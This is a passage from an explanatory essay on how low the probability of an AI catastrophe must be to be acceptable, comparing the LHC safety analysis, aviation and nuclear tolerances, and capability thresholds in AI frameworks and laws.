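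The problem of relying on a tiny probability returns for anyone who considers AI risk negligible but would spend heavily on it because a probability floor multiplied by the number of future lives is huge. It also returns for individual actions. If a donation lowers the risk by 1 in a trillion, the donor is relying on a tiny probability even when the risk itself is 10 percent.

### Tolerances for severe harm

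Ord and colleagues show how to work out how low a risk must be from the number of deaths society would accept. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and a disaster would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, the risk must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a number that low. For an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people, the same limit of 1,000 expected deaths would mean a probability of 1 in 800,000, and the experts' lowest forecast is 640 times that.

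Some older industries have numerical tolerances for serious failures. American aviation regulators aim to keep the chance of a catastrophic system failure to about 1 in a billion per flight hour, and nuclear regulators use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage. Engineers can estimate these probabilities partly from the measured failure rates of components.

AI frameworks generally specify a kind of harm and a level of capability instead of a probability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It required safeguards when a model reached certain capabilities, such as giving novices meaningful help in making known biological weapons. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers "foreseeable and material" risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths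 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but gives no number for "material". Developers who follow the European Union's 2025 code of practice define risk tiers by capability, with a safety margin, and may add probability estimates.

Developers who use a capability threshold don't have to claim to know whether a risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. But the threshold doesn't show which of the two they are accepting, so companies with identical thresholds may tolerate very different risks.

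A numerical tolerance would be only as credible as the arguments behind it. Suppose a regulator allows a risk of 1 in a million per year, and that if the developer's safety argument were wrong, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 percent per year. The argument must then have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and a single argument is unlikely to be that reliable. The LHC's safety report relied on several arguments. It argued that black holes would evaporate, and that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. It also argued that old stars would not have survived if stable black holes were dangerous.

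Two independent arguments that each have a 1 percent chance of failing would just meet the regulator's limit. If the second fails in 10 percent of the cases where the first does, perhaps because the same team made the same assumption in both, the chance that both fail is 1 in 1,000. The risk is then 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times the limit.
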